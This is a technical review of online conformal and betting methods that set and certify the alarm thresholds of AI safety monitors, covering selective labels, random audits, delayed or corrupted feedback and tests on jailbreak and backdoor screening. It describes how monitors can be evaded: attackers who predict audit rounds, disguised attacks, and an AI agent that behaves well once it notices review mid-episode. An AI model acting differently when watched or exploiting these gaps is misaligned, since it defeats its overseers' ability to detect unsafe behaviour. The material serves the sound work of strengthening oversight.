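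Their method, Conformal Selective Acting (CSA), updates a candidate's wealth only when that candidate would have let the episode through, raising it if the episode was safe and lowering it if not. CSA always uses the highest certified candidate, even if some lower ones are not yet certified. To allow for this, it tests each of its 15 candidates more strictly, requiring a wealth of 600 instead of 20 when δ = 5%.

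CSA's formula for the bet makes certification slow when the target is low. With α = 1%, certifying a threshold that never lets an unsafe episode through takes about 1,270 episodes at the largest bet the method allows, but about 62,700 at the bet the formula gives. The paper proves that its certification time is of the best possible order in the gap between the risk and the target, but that result doesn't show how much the time depends on how rare failures are.

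The guarantee covers the actual record of released outputs. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the share of failures among them is at most α plus an allowance that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, for every number N of releases. It requires four conditions:

- The model and its scores are fixed before each label arrives.
- The failure share among released outputs rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the threshold becomes more permissive.
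- A threshold that has become safe stays safe until the next restart.
- The verifier checks every output, including those the system withholds.

The second condition can fail for a monitor because flagging more safe episodes can raise the false-omission rate, as described in the first section. An attacker who adopts a new disguise violates the third. Khosravi and Huo describe a version that restarts at fixed times and withdraws all certificates, but each restart requires roughly 100 to 400 rounds of recertification. In their table of earlier methods, they list Xu and colleagues' method as tolerating non-exchangeable data, although its theorem assumes independent draws.

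In tests on eight sets of specialist questions, the failure share never exceeded the target in any of 480 streams. In five further tests, the researchers kept retraining the model during deployment. CSA stayed within its targets in all 100 runs and released at least half of the answers. Those targets ranged from 15% to 40%, far looser than a monitor would need.

CSA was also tested on medical and mathematics questions rearranged to make the order as difficult as possible. It had no violations in 160 streams, compared with 135 for ACI, which isn't designed to keep the running share of failures below the target at every moment. But CSA released nothing in nine of the 16 settings, so the abstract's statement that it combined safety with continued releases in every setting is wrong for these tests.

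### Shifts caused by the system's own updates

Sometimes the data change because the operator retrains the system on its own recent actions. The operator then knows part of the shift, namely the probability that each version of the system would have chosen each recorded action. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to weight past losses and estimate the risk of several candidate versions, from more to less cautious. It then adds a margin for the largest likely error among all the estimates, calculated with a bootstrap, a simulation that randomly reweights the data. The operator chooses only among versions whose estimated risk plus margin is within the target. If none qualifies, the operator uses a fallback already known to be safe.

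This guarantee is weaker than the others in this section because it holds only as the amount of data grows without bound, and it applies to each round separately. With δ = 5%, about five rounds in 100 could exceed the target. Guo and colleagues also assume that the situations the system meets are independent draws from a fixed source, so the method corrects for changes in the system's behaviour but not for changes in what attackers send it.

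### How much a monitor must flag

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied when a risk target can be met at all. The systems in the study extract names from text, fill in structured records or answer questions, and withhold an answer when their confidence is too low. As in CSA, the risk is the average error among released answers, which corresponds to a monitor's false-omission rate.

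If the average error over all cases, μ, is above the target α, the system must withhold at least a share

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. The proof is a count. Let p be the share of cases released. Released cases contribute at most αp to the overall error, and withheld cases at most 1 − p, even if every one of them is wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to the formula. With an error rate of 24% and a 10% target, a system must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. This minimum requires a score that picks out the wrong answers perfectly. With a useless score, the only way to meet the target is to release nothing.

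For a monitor, μ is the share of unsafe episodes. If 3% are unsafe and the false-omission target is 1%, the monitor must flag at least 2% of episodes. If only 0.1% are unsafe, the minimum is zero, because a monitor that never raises an alarm already meets the target. This minimum follows from the false-omission target and doesn't show what share of attacks the monitor catches.

Kotte also compared betting with two closed-form bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, using fixed calibration sets. Betting certified a threshold in 80 combinations, and the bounds did so in 72 and 51. No certified threshold exceeded its target on the test data. Of the 80 combinations certified by betting, 72 came from one dataset, on which the models' average error was only about 3%. On most other datasets, the error was so far above the targets that few thresholds could pass.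 Betting had the largest advantage when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the data used for calibration, it certified 4.2% of combinations, compared with 1.9% and 1.1% for the bounds.

### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte then tested a fixed threshold and ACI under a gradual shift, with calibration cases from the earlier part of a dataset and test cases from the later part. The fixed threshold exceeded its target in 15 of 25 configurations, and ACI in 1. When Kotte made difficult cases up to three times as common, the fixed threshold's violations rose from 8% to 56% of configurations, while ACI's stayed below 12%.

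The harder test moved a threshold from one dataset to another, for example from news articles to social media posts. The target was 10%, but average error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%. Over 16 transfers, the results were:

| Method | Transfers above the target | Answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 | None or almost none in the two that complied |
| ACI, at each of seven step sizes | 14 of 16 | None or almost none in the two that complied |
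| Certified monitor with labels for every case | 0 of 16 | None |

The certified monitor succeeded by withholding every answer, but it did release answers where the target was attainable. It released 65% on structured records with a 10% target and up to 97% on news articles with a 40% target. In one transfer from news to social media, also with a 40% target, it released 56% without a violation, although the floor would have allowed about 94%.

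The results for ACI are less reliable. The update rule in the paper lowers the confidence required for release after an error, when it should raise it. The average share of answers withheld also fell from 59% to 26% as the step size grew, which is consistent with a reversed rule. If the experiments used the rule as printed, they did not fairly test ACI, either under gradual shift, where the result was good, or on the transfers, where it was bad.

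A corrected rule would still have failed on the transfers, because Kotte's version of ACI counts a withheld answer as zero error. It therefore steers the error rate across all checks towards 10%, rather than the error rate among released answers. If it released half of the answers, about 20% of the released answers would be wrong.

### Labels only from cases let through

Kotte argues that ACI failed because it learned only from released answers, and offers a proof that no method can give a certified guarantee with such labels under arbitrary shift. The operator has to decide whether to let an episode through before learning its label, so an adversary can make the first episode let through unsafe. At that moment, 100% of the episodes let through are unsafe, which is above any target. A method guaranteed to keep this share within α at all times, with probability 1 − δ, can therefore have at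 most a δ probability of ever letting an episode through.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on the missing labels. The same adversary defeats a monitor that receives a label for every episode, including Kotte's own certified monitor. For each fixed threshold, that monitor's theorem bounds the average probability that the past cases the threshold would have let through were unsafe, given what was known before each label. It doesn't bound the actual share of unsafe episodes let through or the risk of the next episode.

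The obstacle also disappears if the promise allows a few extra failures. Suppose the operator applies the adaptive update only to episodes let through, lowering τ by γ(1−α) after an unsafe one and raising it by γα after a safe one. Once τ reaches 0 or below, nothing gets through and τ stops moving. By the same sum as for the capped rule, the number of unsafe episodes among the first N let through is always less than

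αN + τ(1)/γ + (1 − α).

With α = 1%, τ(1) = 0.40 and γ = 0.05, the bound on misses is just under αN + 9. It holds for any sequence and requires no labels from flagged episodes. But the monitor may end up flagging everything permanently, because once it does, no new labels arrive to raise τ again.

Missing labels also slow certification. Khosravi and Huo point out that if the verifier checks only released outputs, the accounts for more permissive thresholds stop changing, so the system can't move beyond its current threshold. When Kotte's monitor had labels only from released answers, it had to release some answers to learn anything. It exceeded the target on 14 of the 16 transfers.

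Operators of AI monitors usually have the opposite set of labels, those from episodes that raised an alarm. While τ is 0, every episode raises an alarm and gets a label, so the certificates are sound. Once τ rises, episodes that score below it go unlabelled, so later evidence cannot show that the certified threshold has become unsafe.

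## 2024 to 2026: when the monitor does not learn what it missed

If an operator labels only the episodes the monitor flags, every unsafe episode on record is one the monitor caught, so the adaptive update can only raise the threshold τ.

Suppose 1% of unsafe cases score below 0.40, 10% below 0.60, 50% below 0.80 and 75% below 0.90, with the scores spread evenly between these points. The monitor starts at τ = 0.40 with a target α of 1% and a step size γ of 0.05, so each catch raises τ by 0.0005. On average, this happens:

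| Unsafe cases so far | Caught | Missed | Recorded miss rate | True miss rate | Threshold τ | Chance of missing the next one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0.40 | 1% |
| 424 | 400 | 24 | 0% | 6% | 0.60 | 10% |
| 1,011 | 800 | 211 | 0% | 21% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1,566 | 1,000 | 566 | 0% | 36% | 0.90 | 75% |

At 200 unsafe cases a week, this takes about eight weeks. Alarms become rarer during that time, which could be mistaken for an improvement. The betting test for the miss rate gives no warning, because every recorded catch shrinks the gambler's wealth. Capping τ at 0.40 would stop the rise, but τ would never fall without recorded misses, so the adaptive monitor would behave like a fixed one.

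Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because the only way to find a bad apple is to bite into it. In the setting *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines, the learner sees the true label only after predicting 1, which for a monitor means raising an alarm. Similarly, a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only by granting bail. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training a model only on accepted cases can make the most extreme parameter setting allowed wrongly appear best, because the loss on those cases keeps falling as the parameter rises.

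### Random audits

The basic fix is to label a random sample of the episodes that raised no alarm. Gammerman and Vovk discussed an early version, in which a program reads postcodes in a mail sorting centre and a "lazy" teacher labels only some of the envelopes, since the program would be pointless if a person had to label them all. They report that when the data are exchangeable, labelling every tenth envelope is enough for the error rate to settle at its target.

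A monitor facing attackers needs a less predictable schedule than every tenth episode. Suppose the operator reviews all flagged episodes and, after each episode that ends without an alarm, decides at random whether to audit it, with probability p. The update then has three cases:

- A flagged unsafe episode raises τ by γα, as before.
- A miss found in an audit lowers τ by γ(1−α)/p.
- Any other episode leaves τ unchanged.

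With p = 5%, each miss found counts as 20, so the expected adjustment after a miss is the same as if the operator saw every miss.

The bound on misses follows from the usual sum. Let the monitor miss M of N unsafe cases, and let audits find F of those misses. A miss requires τ to be above 0, so τ always stays above −γ(1−α)/p. Adding up the moves gives

τ(N+1) − τ(1) = γα(N − M) − γ(1−α)F/p.

Let D = M − F/p be the true number of misses minus the audits' estimate of it. Replacing F/p by M − D and using the lower limit on τ gives

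M < αN + τ(1)/γ + (1−α)/p + (1−α)D.

This holds for every sequence of cases and audits. D has an average of zero, because each miss adds 1 to M and, with probability p, adds 1/p to the estimate. The average number of misses is therefore below

αN + τ(1)/γ + (1−α)/p.

With α = 1%, τ(1) = 0.40, γ = 0.05 and p = 5%, the monitor misses on average at most 28 more cases than the permitted 1%. With a label for every case, the excess was at most 9.

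The proof holds even if an attacker chooses each episode after seeing the results of all earlier audits. But the operator must wait until an episode is over before randomly choosing whether to audit it. If an AI agent can tell halfway through that someone is reviewing its work, it may behave well for the rest of the episode, and the audited episodes would then no longer represent the others.

### How much audits reveal

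The excess of 28 is an average, and the actual number of misses also depends on D. Each miss adds (1−p)/p to the variance of D, or 19 when p = 5%. A 1% miss rate over 100,000 unsafe cases gives 1,000 misses, so the standard deviation of D is √(1,000 × 19) ≈ 138 misses, or about 0.14 percentage points. The miss rate then has roughly a 95% chance of being below about 1.3%, whereas with full labels it could not have exceeded 1.01%. After 10,000 unsafe cases, the standard deviation is about 0.44 points, almost half the target.

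Audits also find misses slowly. If a monitor checks 10,000 episodes a week, 200 of them unsafe, and misses 1% of the unsafe ones, it misses two a week. Auditing 5% of unflagged episodes takes about 465 reviews a week and finds one miss every ten weeks on average. If a new way of disguising unsafe behavior always gets past the monitor, these audits first find it on the 20th attempt on average, and there is a 5% chance that they miss all of the first 60 attempts.

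The correction is then abrupt. With γ = 0.05, one audited miss lowers τ by 0.99. A monitor with τ at 0.40 would therefore flag everything until it had caught about 1,180 more unsafe cases, which takes six weeks. With γ = 0.005, the drop is only 0.099, but the average excess can reach 100 misses.

An operator can audit some episodes more often than others, for example those just below the threshold, and weight each miss by the reciprocal of its audit probability. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-quality system in production that estimates its miss rate this way. Reviewers label most of the items it escalates, but only a sample of those it passes automatically. The system also limits extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but undercounts misses, mainly where audits are rarest. If an item has a 1% chance of an audit and the limit is 20, a miss found there counts as 20 instead of 100.

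Uniform samples can also certify a monitor's recent performance. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, label a random sample from a recent window of cases and compute an upper bound on the window's average loss. When the bound exceeds the target, the system stops acting on its own predictions, hands cases to people and can then retrain the model or restore an earlier version. The guarantee covers all windows up to a fixed end date at once. But the bound averages over all cases, safe and unsafe. Even for a single window, 300 random labels without a miss show only that misses make up less than about 1% of all cases. If 2% of cases are unsafe, the monitor could still be missing half of them.

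### Labels that arrive with a known probability

The audit rule treats flagged and unflagged episodes differently, whereas in the earlier research on intermittent feedback, any label may be missing, whether the prediction was right or wrong. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), which is about robots that learn from a human expert, extended adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to this setting. If the label at time t arrives with probability p(t), the extended method multiplies the usual ACI update by 1/p(t) when the label arrives and makes no update when it is missing. The coverage guarantee depends on the smallest of these probabilities.

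Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, built prior knowledge about the scores into the same kind of update. For scores between 0 and 1, a constant step size and no prior knowledge, their bound says that the expected error rate after N steps is within

(1/γ + 1/p)/N

of the target, where p is the smallest probability of seeing a label. With γ = 0.05 and p = 5%, this is 40/N, compared with 21/N for full labels. They tested the method on locating devices in three buildings from wireless signals, with labels available for 50%, 30% and 10% of the cases. Over 2,400 cases the error rate settled at its 10% target, while a Bayesian method without a coverage guarantee ended above it.

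The expectation averages over which labels arrive, so it leaves out the kind of noise computed above for audits. The bound also requires p to be above zero for every case. When operators label only flagged episodes, a miss has no chance of getting a label, so 1/p is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

### Wrong labels

An audit helps only if the reviewer recognises an unsafe episode. If reviewers recognise half the misses they see, the audit rule settles at a true miss rate of about 2% instead of 1%. If they recognise a tenth, it settles at about 9%. Well-disguised attacks are likely to fool both the monitor and the reviewer.

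The opposite mistake can be even more disruptive because unflagged episodes are overwhelmingly safe. In the example above, auditing 465 episodes a week uncovers a real miss every ten weeks. A reviewer who wrongly labels one safe episode in 1,000 as unsafe will report a false miss about every two weeks. The false reports outnumber the real ones by almost five to one, and each lowers τ as much as a real one. An operator can largely avoid this by having a second person check every apparent miss, since there are few of them.

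Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, analysed what happens when error and success reports are sometimes reversed, by accident or by an attacker. Their bound on the distance from the target has three parts. The first is the usual margin, which shrinks over time. The second is the difference between the number of errors reported as successes and the number of successes reported as errors, because equal numbers cancel. The third comes from the threshold drifting far outside the range of the scores, which can happen when false reports keep moving it in the same direction.

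In their image-classification test with a 10% target, random reversals made the method too cautious. At that target, successes are nine times as common as errors, so reversals create more false errors than false successes. As reversals became more frequent, coverage approached 100% and the prediction sets grew to include almost all 100 classes. If a monitor had a 1% target and received a report on every unsafe case, reversing 1% of the reports would be enough to lower τ until the monitor flagged everything.

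The simpler of the two repairs Wang and colleagues propose is to ignore any report that cannot be true. For example, when τ is at or below 0, the monitor flags everything, so a reported miss must be false. This stops the drift but does not correct wrong reports while τ is within its normal range.

The other repair estimates how often reports are reversed. It uses test rounds in which the system outputs either every possible answer or none, so the correct report is known. In the image test, 50 such rounds gave an estimate good enough to bring coverage back close to 90%. A monitor, however, would have to raise no alarm in some of these rounds, whatever the score. The estimate also assumes that both kinds of reversal are equally likely, which is doubtful for human reviewers. A safer option is to mix known unsafe examples into the audits and count how many the reviewers recognise, though invented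 examples may be easier to recognise than real attacks.

### Labels only for correct predictions

A user searching for a document can pick the right one from a list of suggestions, but if it isn't listed, the user can only report that the search failed. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents a method for this situation that starts with prediction sets containing every possible answer and narrows them as labels arrive.

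When a set leaves out the right answer, the method records the case as if its score were exactly at the current threshold. Ignoring such cases would make the record look better than it is, leading to more errors and more ignored cases. The true score is not needed because the threshold depends only on how many cases lie below it. The method also subtracts a safety margin and moves the threshold in only one direction.

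If all cases are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the threshold is ever too lax during T cases is at most 2/T. This guarantee requires a very cautious margin of √(ln T / t) after t cases. In tests with 10,000 cases and a 10% target, the sets could therefore begin to narrow only after about 920 cases. With a 1% target and 100,000 unsafe cases, the margin would never fall to 1%, so a monitor would flag every case.

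Ge and colleagues compared their method with ACI on image classification, document search and setting reserve prices in auctions. ACI normally keeps a growing record of past scores, but here it could add only the scores of correct predictions, and its coverage fell short of 90% in all three tasks. A rule that moved the threshold directly, with shrinking steps, reached 90%, though more slowly than the new method. The missing scores did not affect this rule because it uses only whether each prediction was right.

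*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extended this kind of feedback to data that an adversary chooses. Both methods still receive a signal that an error has occurred, even if they don't receive the right answer. A monitor that lets an unsafe episode through usually gets no such signal, so the operator doesn't know the total number of unsafe episodes, which is the denominator of the miss rate.

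### Feedback only on what gets through

Users can rate the answers a chatbot gives but not the ones it withholds. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) treats choosing a confidence threshold in this setting as a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one played. The paper's method, ExAUL, controls the share of wrong answers among those given, which corresponds to a monitor's false-omission rate.

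ExAUL chooses among 1,000 thresholds at random, favouring those that have done well. Each outcome gives it information about many thresholds at once. If an answer turns out to be wrong, every threshold that would have released it would have made the same mistake. If the system withholds an answer, every stricter threshold would have withheld it too, with a known penalty. This gives ExAUL a guarantee of the same order as with full feedback.

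For any sequence of T questions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of wrong answers is at most the target share of the answers given, plus a term of order √T. The constants are large, so with 1,000 thresholds and δ = 5%, it takes about 1.7 million questions to guarantee that the excess over the target is at most 1% of all questions.

The tests used much shorter runs and looser targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 60,000 questions from two datasets, with a target of 10% wrong answers. The share of wrong answers was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder dataset and 13.8% when four-fifths did. A smaller language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges about 92% of the time, so its own error rate was close to the one being controlled.

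### Late labels

A review may take days, and some harm comes to light only after weeks. In the plain update rule with a label for every case, the effect of a delay is easy to bound. Suppose each label arrives before D further unsafe cases have been decided. By the time τ reaches 0, the operator may not yet know about the latest misses, so the limit on excess misses becomes

τ(1)/γ + D(1−α)

instead of τ(1)/γ + (1−α). *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* proves a bound with the same factor D. At 200 unsafe cases a week, a two-week delay can add nearly 400 misses.

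Another solution is to run several copies of the controller in turn. If labels arrive at most d rounds late, d + 1 copies are enough, because each copy gets the label for its last decision before it makes the next one. Liu proves that the hard limit on total errors still holds. However, the monitor flags everything for longer at the start. With a 1% target and ten copies, it does so for the first 990 unsafe cases instead of the first 99.

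Reviewers may also be unable to keep every case open until its outcome is known. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies a system that can follow only a limited number of cases at a time and loses the feedback on any case it stops following. To follow every case, the system needs room for D + 1 cases, where D is the longest delay in rounds. If each episode is one round, a monitor that handles 10,000 episodes a week with delays of up to two weeks needs room for about 20,000 open cases.

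Late labels can also be out of date. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the delay itself matters less than whether the old information still applies to the current case. If attackers change their methods every week, a correction based on labels from two weeks ago may set the threshold for attacks that have already stopped.

### Either predict or ask

Many monitoring systems use a low-compute monitor for most inputs and send the rest to a person or a stronger model. The operator learns the true labels of the inputs sent on, but not of those the first monitor decides itself. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a strict rule that in each round the system may output a prediction set or ask for the label, but not both. Its method is called online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ).

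OCPQ starts from a classifier that gives each category a probability, and a short list of thresholds m between 0 and 1. The prediction set contains every category whose probability is within m of the highest. With m = 0 it contains only the most likely category, and with m = 1 it contains all of them. A round then goes as follows:

1. With probability ε, OCPQ asks for the label and outputs no prediction. Otherwise, it picks a threshold at random and outputs the corresponding set.
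2. After a query, it works out the reward each threshold would have earned. The reward is 0 if the set would have left out the true category and 1 − m(1−β) if not, so narrower sets earn more.
3. It adds 1 − (1 − reward)/ε to each threshold's running total after a query, and 1 to every total after a prediction.
4. It makes each threshold's probability in later rounds proportional to exp(η · total), where η is the learning rate.

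Dividing by ε works like the weight 1/p in the audits. On average, a threshold's total grows by exactly its true reward, even though OCPQ receives only a small share of the labels.

The number β sets the coverage guarantee. The threshold m = 1 is always right and earns a reward of β each round, so the best fixed threshold earns at least βT over T rounds. Each correct prediction earns at most 1, and incorrect predictions earn nothing. If OCPQ's total reward falls short of the best fixed threshold's by at most R, then at least βT − R of its predictions are correct.

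Skalse and colleagues bound the expected shortfall by the sum of three terms. With K thresholds, learning which one is best costs ln K/η, the queries cost εT because they earn nothing, and the noise in the estimates costs ηT/ε. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3)√(ln K) gives all three terms the order T^(2/3). The expected coverage is then at least

β − (2√(ln K) + 1)/T^(1/3),

and OCPQ asks for an expected share T^(−1/3) of the labels. The paper counts queries as uncovered, so coverage among the predictions actually made is higher. Skalse and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order T^(2/3) for the worst-case shortfall, and that choosing when to ask, based on the input or on past results, doesn't help in the worst case.

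With six thresholds, the guarantee puts expected coverage within one percentage point of β only after about 50 million rounds, with 135,000 queries. If an operator wants to control the false-negative rate, only unsafe episodes count towards the 50 million.

For coverage alone, the intermittent version of ACI is simpler than OCPQ and does better. It works here because a queried label shows whether the current threshold would have been right, even though the method never receives the outcome of a prediction it made. With γ = 0.05 and queries in 5% of rounds, its expected error rate after 8,584 rounds is within half a percentage point of the target, if the queries themselves are not counted as uncovered. OCPQ's bound for the same number of rounds is 18 points. OCPQ adds a bound on regret, which rules out methods that reach the right average by alternating between useless extremes.

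### The test on safety prompts

Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for language models that includes plain requests and versions rewritten to evade safeguards. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort prompts into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. They used 10,719 plain prompts for training and no rewritten ones. On separate test prompts, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.785 on plain prompts to 0.591 on rewritten ones.

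They then ran OCPQ on 8,584 plain and 6,404 rewritten prompts, as two separate streams, each in ten random orders. OCPQ asked for about 5% of the labels. Coverage stayed above the theoretical bound, but the rewritten prompts needed larger sets. With β = 0.75 on the rewritten prompts, the number of thresholds made a considerable difference:

| Thresholds | Coverage, counting queries as uncovered | Average number of categories in a set |
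|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.6% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 72.1% | 2.99 |

In this comparison, OCPQ used 32 thresholds, while ACI could set its threshold to any value and received the label after every prediction. At the same coverage, ACI produced smaller sets, but the difference was modest considering that OCPQ received only about a twentieth of the labels.

This is encouraging for operators with few labels, but the test was easier for OCPQ than a real deployment would be. Each stream was in random order, so nothing changed systematically during the test, and ACI's main advantage with full labels is that it can follow such changes. Coverage of 72% to 78% is also far from what a monitor with a 1% target needs.

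Coverage in this test is also averaged over safe and unsafe prompts, so it doesn't measure how many unsafe prompts a monitor would catch. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the prediction set contained any kind of risk would catch every unsafe prompt whose true category was in the set. But if 10% of prompts were unsafe, that monitor could have 90% coverage and still miss every unsafe prompt.

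### Attackers who react

OCPQ's theorems assume an oblivious adversary, one who fixes the whole stream of cases before the first round. This adversary may know the classifier, the algorithm and the coverage target, and may make the cases as difficult as possible, but cannot change them in response to what the system does. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after it is blocked violates this assumption.

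Comparing a monitor with the best fixed threshold is unreliable when the attacker adapts. Suppose a monitor with τ = 0.40 meets an attacker whose prompts all score 0.35. A fixed threshold of 0.30 would have caught all of those prompts. But if the monitor had used 0.30, the attacker would have noticed the blocks and looked for prompts that score 0.25. The recorded stream doesn't show how another threshold would have performed, so low regret on that stream doesn't mean the monitor's thresholds were well chosen.

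The coverage bound depends less on this assumption because it needs only the comparison with m = 1, which is right whatever the attacker sends. The same argument still bounds expected coverage if the attacker reacts to earlier rounds but cannot predict the next random choice, although Skalse and colleagues leave reactive attackers to future work. An attacker who can predict when OCPQ will ask for a label can defeat it completely by sending easy cases in those rounds and hard ones in the rest.

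The rewritten prompts in the WildGuardMix test existed before the test began, so nobody was adapting them to OCPQ. But ExAUL's theorem allows for an adversary who responds to past rounds. Lee and colleagues tested this with a language model that was shown the system's earlier decisions and chose questions to make the system fail. The model began with only hard questions, and ExAUL withheld most answers in response, which lowered the error share. The model then mixed hard questions on which the system's confidence was too high with easy ones on which it was low. Over 15,000 rounds, ExAUL kept the share of wrong answers below its target of 20%.

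## How the methods have done on working monitors, 2025 to 2026

Most experiments so far have used share prices, photographs or quiz questions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also tried the methods on monitors that predict collisions, check language models' answers or screen prompts, always with simulated or recorded data. Some of these monitors adjusted their thresholds as cases arrived, while others used fixed thresholds.

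### An adaptive monitor for simulated cars

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, used adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in a monitor that predicts collisions. They tested it on two simulated cars, one that steers through hallways using 21 laser distance readings and one that shares a two-lane race track with other vehicles. At every time step, a neural network predicts the car's path over the next five steps. The monitor takes the smallest distance to any obstacle along that path and subtracts the required clearance, which is 0.3 metres in the hallway and 5.4 metres on the track. It raises an alarm when the result is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

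ACI adjusts this allowance during the drive, with a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. The true margin becomes known five steps later whether or not the monitor raised an alarm, so every prediction gets a label, an advantage few monitors of AI systems have.

Lin and colleagues also tried retraining. They trained additional networks on the paths that the original network had predicted worst, and the system used the network whose training data best matched the current path. The table shows average results over ten trials. A miss is an unpredicted breach of the required clearance. The last three columns show the share of alarms that were false.

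| Condition | Missed, fixed allowance | Missed, adaptive | Missed, adaptive and retrained | False, fixed | False, adaptive | False, adaptive and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway as in training | 34% | 10% | – | 32% | 44% | – |
| Hallway, five laser readings missing | 44% | 44% | 6% | 15% | 8% | 24% |
| Hallway, strong noise in the readings | 10% | 4% | 2% | 21% | 39% | 21% |
| Track, up to five other cars instead of one | 10% | 3% | 2% | 33% | 46% | 41% |

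The adaptive allowance cut misses by more than half when readings were noisy or there was extra traffic, but it also raised the share of alarms that were false. When five readings were missing, it did not reduce misses, and all of the improvement came from retraining. A fixed method designed to tolerate limited shift missed between 23% and 55% in the three unfamiliar conditions, where the shift always exceeded the method's limit.

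ACI could miss 44% of breaches and still meet its 10% target because the target counts prediction errors over all time steps. An error is a step on which the true margin falls short of the predicted one by more than the allowance. Every miss is an error of this kind: without an alarm, the predicted margin was at least as large as the allowance, and in a breach the true margin was below zero. The target therefore limits misses per check, so if a breach is imminent on 5% of steps, the monitor can miss all of them. (The algorithm compares each prediction with the allowance in use five steps later, so even this limit is approximate.)

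The runs are also short for a long-run guarantee. A hallway run lasts at most 200 steps, and over 200 steps the theorem allows an error rate of up to about 20.5%.

### Adapting to changing questions and prompts

PACE is designed to adapt proactively to changes in users' questions so that language models' answers stay factual. *Beyond Reactivity* (2026) describes it as a form of ACI with a variable step size. The step size depends on an estimate of how much the incoming data have shifted and on how far recent coverage is from the target. The working level can therefore start to move faster as soon as the questions look different, before many errors have occurred.

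On question-answering tasks, PACE reduced the deviation from the target error rate by up to 60% compared with other adaptive methods, and coverage recovered more than 2.5 times as fast after abrupt shifts. Both figures are relative, so the remaining error can still be large. If a 60% reduction cut a deviation from 5 percentage points to 2, a monitor with a 1% target could still have a 3% miss rate. The early signal also helps only if the shift is visible in the questions, so it would not help against an attack disguised well enough to look ordinary.

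OSCS (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screens for malicious prompts and adapts without any labels from deployment. For each prompt, it estimates the local false discovery rate, which here is the probability that a prompt with that score is malicious. To do this, it compares how common the score is in the incoming stream with how common it would be among harmless prompts alone. If scores around 0.30 are twice as common as harmless prompts can explain, about half of the prompts with those scores are malicious. OSCS updates its estimate of how common scores are in the stream after every prompt and accepts or rejects prompts accordingly.

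A rule of this type limits the false-omission rate, which is low anyway when attacks are rare. Hu and colleagues prove that the rate exceeds its target by at most a small amount. According to the *OSCS* abstract, this excess vanishes over time under mild conditions.

*OSCS* reports that control held across its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training. According to its code repository, the backdoor tests used news articles, reviews and hate speech, four ways of planting triggers, and streams of 20,000 inputs. The models under attack were RoBERTa and BERT, which are much smaller than current chatbots.

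Eliminating the need for labels would remove the biggest practical obstacle to adaptive thresholds, but comparing scores has little power to detect rare attacks. Suppose 500 harmless prompts a week score between 0.30 and 0.35, and an attacker adds 20 disguised ones. The harmless count varies by about 22 from week to week, so the excess would take five weeks to reach twice the chance variation. By then the attacker would have sent 100 disguised prompts. A 4% rise in harmless prompts with such scores would produce the same excess.

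### Fixed thresholds for whole conversations

A monitor that checks an agent after every action has many chances to raise a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability that a successful run ever triggers an alarm. In the paper's tests, a second model scores each step for how likely the agent's final answer is to be correct. E-valuator then computes a ratio by dividing how common the scores so far are among failed runs by how common they are among successful ones.

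If the operator knew this ratio exactly, it would be an e-process for the hypothesis that the run will succeed. Ville's inequality would then guarantee that raising an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α flags at most a share α of successful runs. But E-valuator has to estimate the ratio from labelled runs, with a separate logistic regression for each step, and the estimate can be wrong. The researchers therefore take a second set of successful runs, record the highest ratio each one reached, and set the cutoff near the top of these values. The cutoff does not change during deployment.

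Using the highest value makes the guarantee apply to whole runs. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, and the operator doesn't need to know the number of steps in advance. But the runs must be independent draws from the same source as the calibration runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and the language model Claude Sonnet 4. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs:

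| Method | False alarms | Failed runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated score | 60% | 16% |
| Estimated ratio, cutoff from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 16% |
| Calibrated threshold on the score | 12% | 64% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 22% |

E-valuator had fewer misses than the other method that stayed within the limit. It still missed more than a fifth of failed runs and flagged almost a third of successful ones, and its guarantee does not limit misses.

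Sadhuka and colleagues suggest that an operator who wants to limit misses could swap the two hypotheses. The monitor would then treat every run as unsafe until the evidence for success was strong enough to clear it. That works for approving finished work, but the monitor would raise an alarm on an uncleared run only when the run ended.

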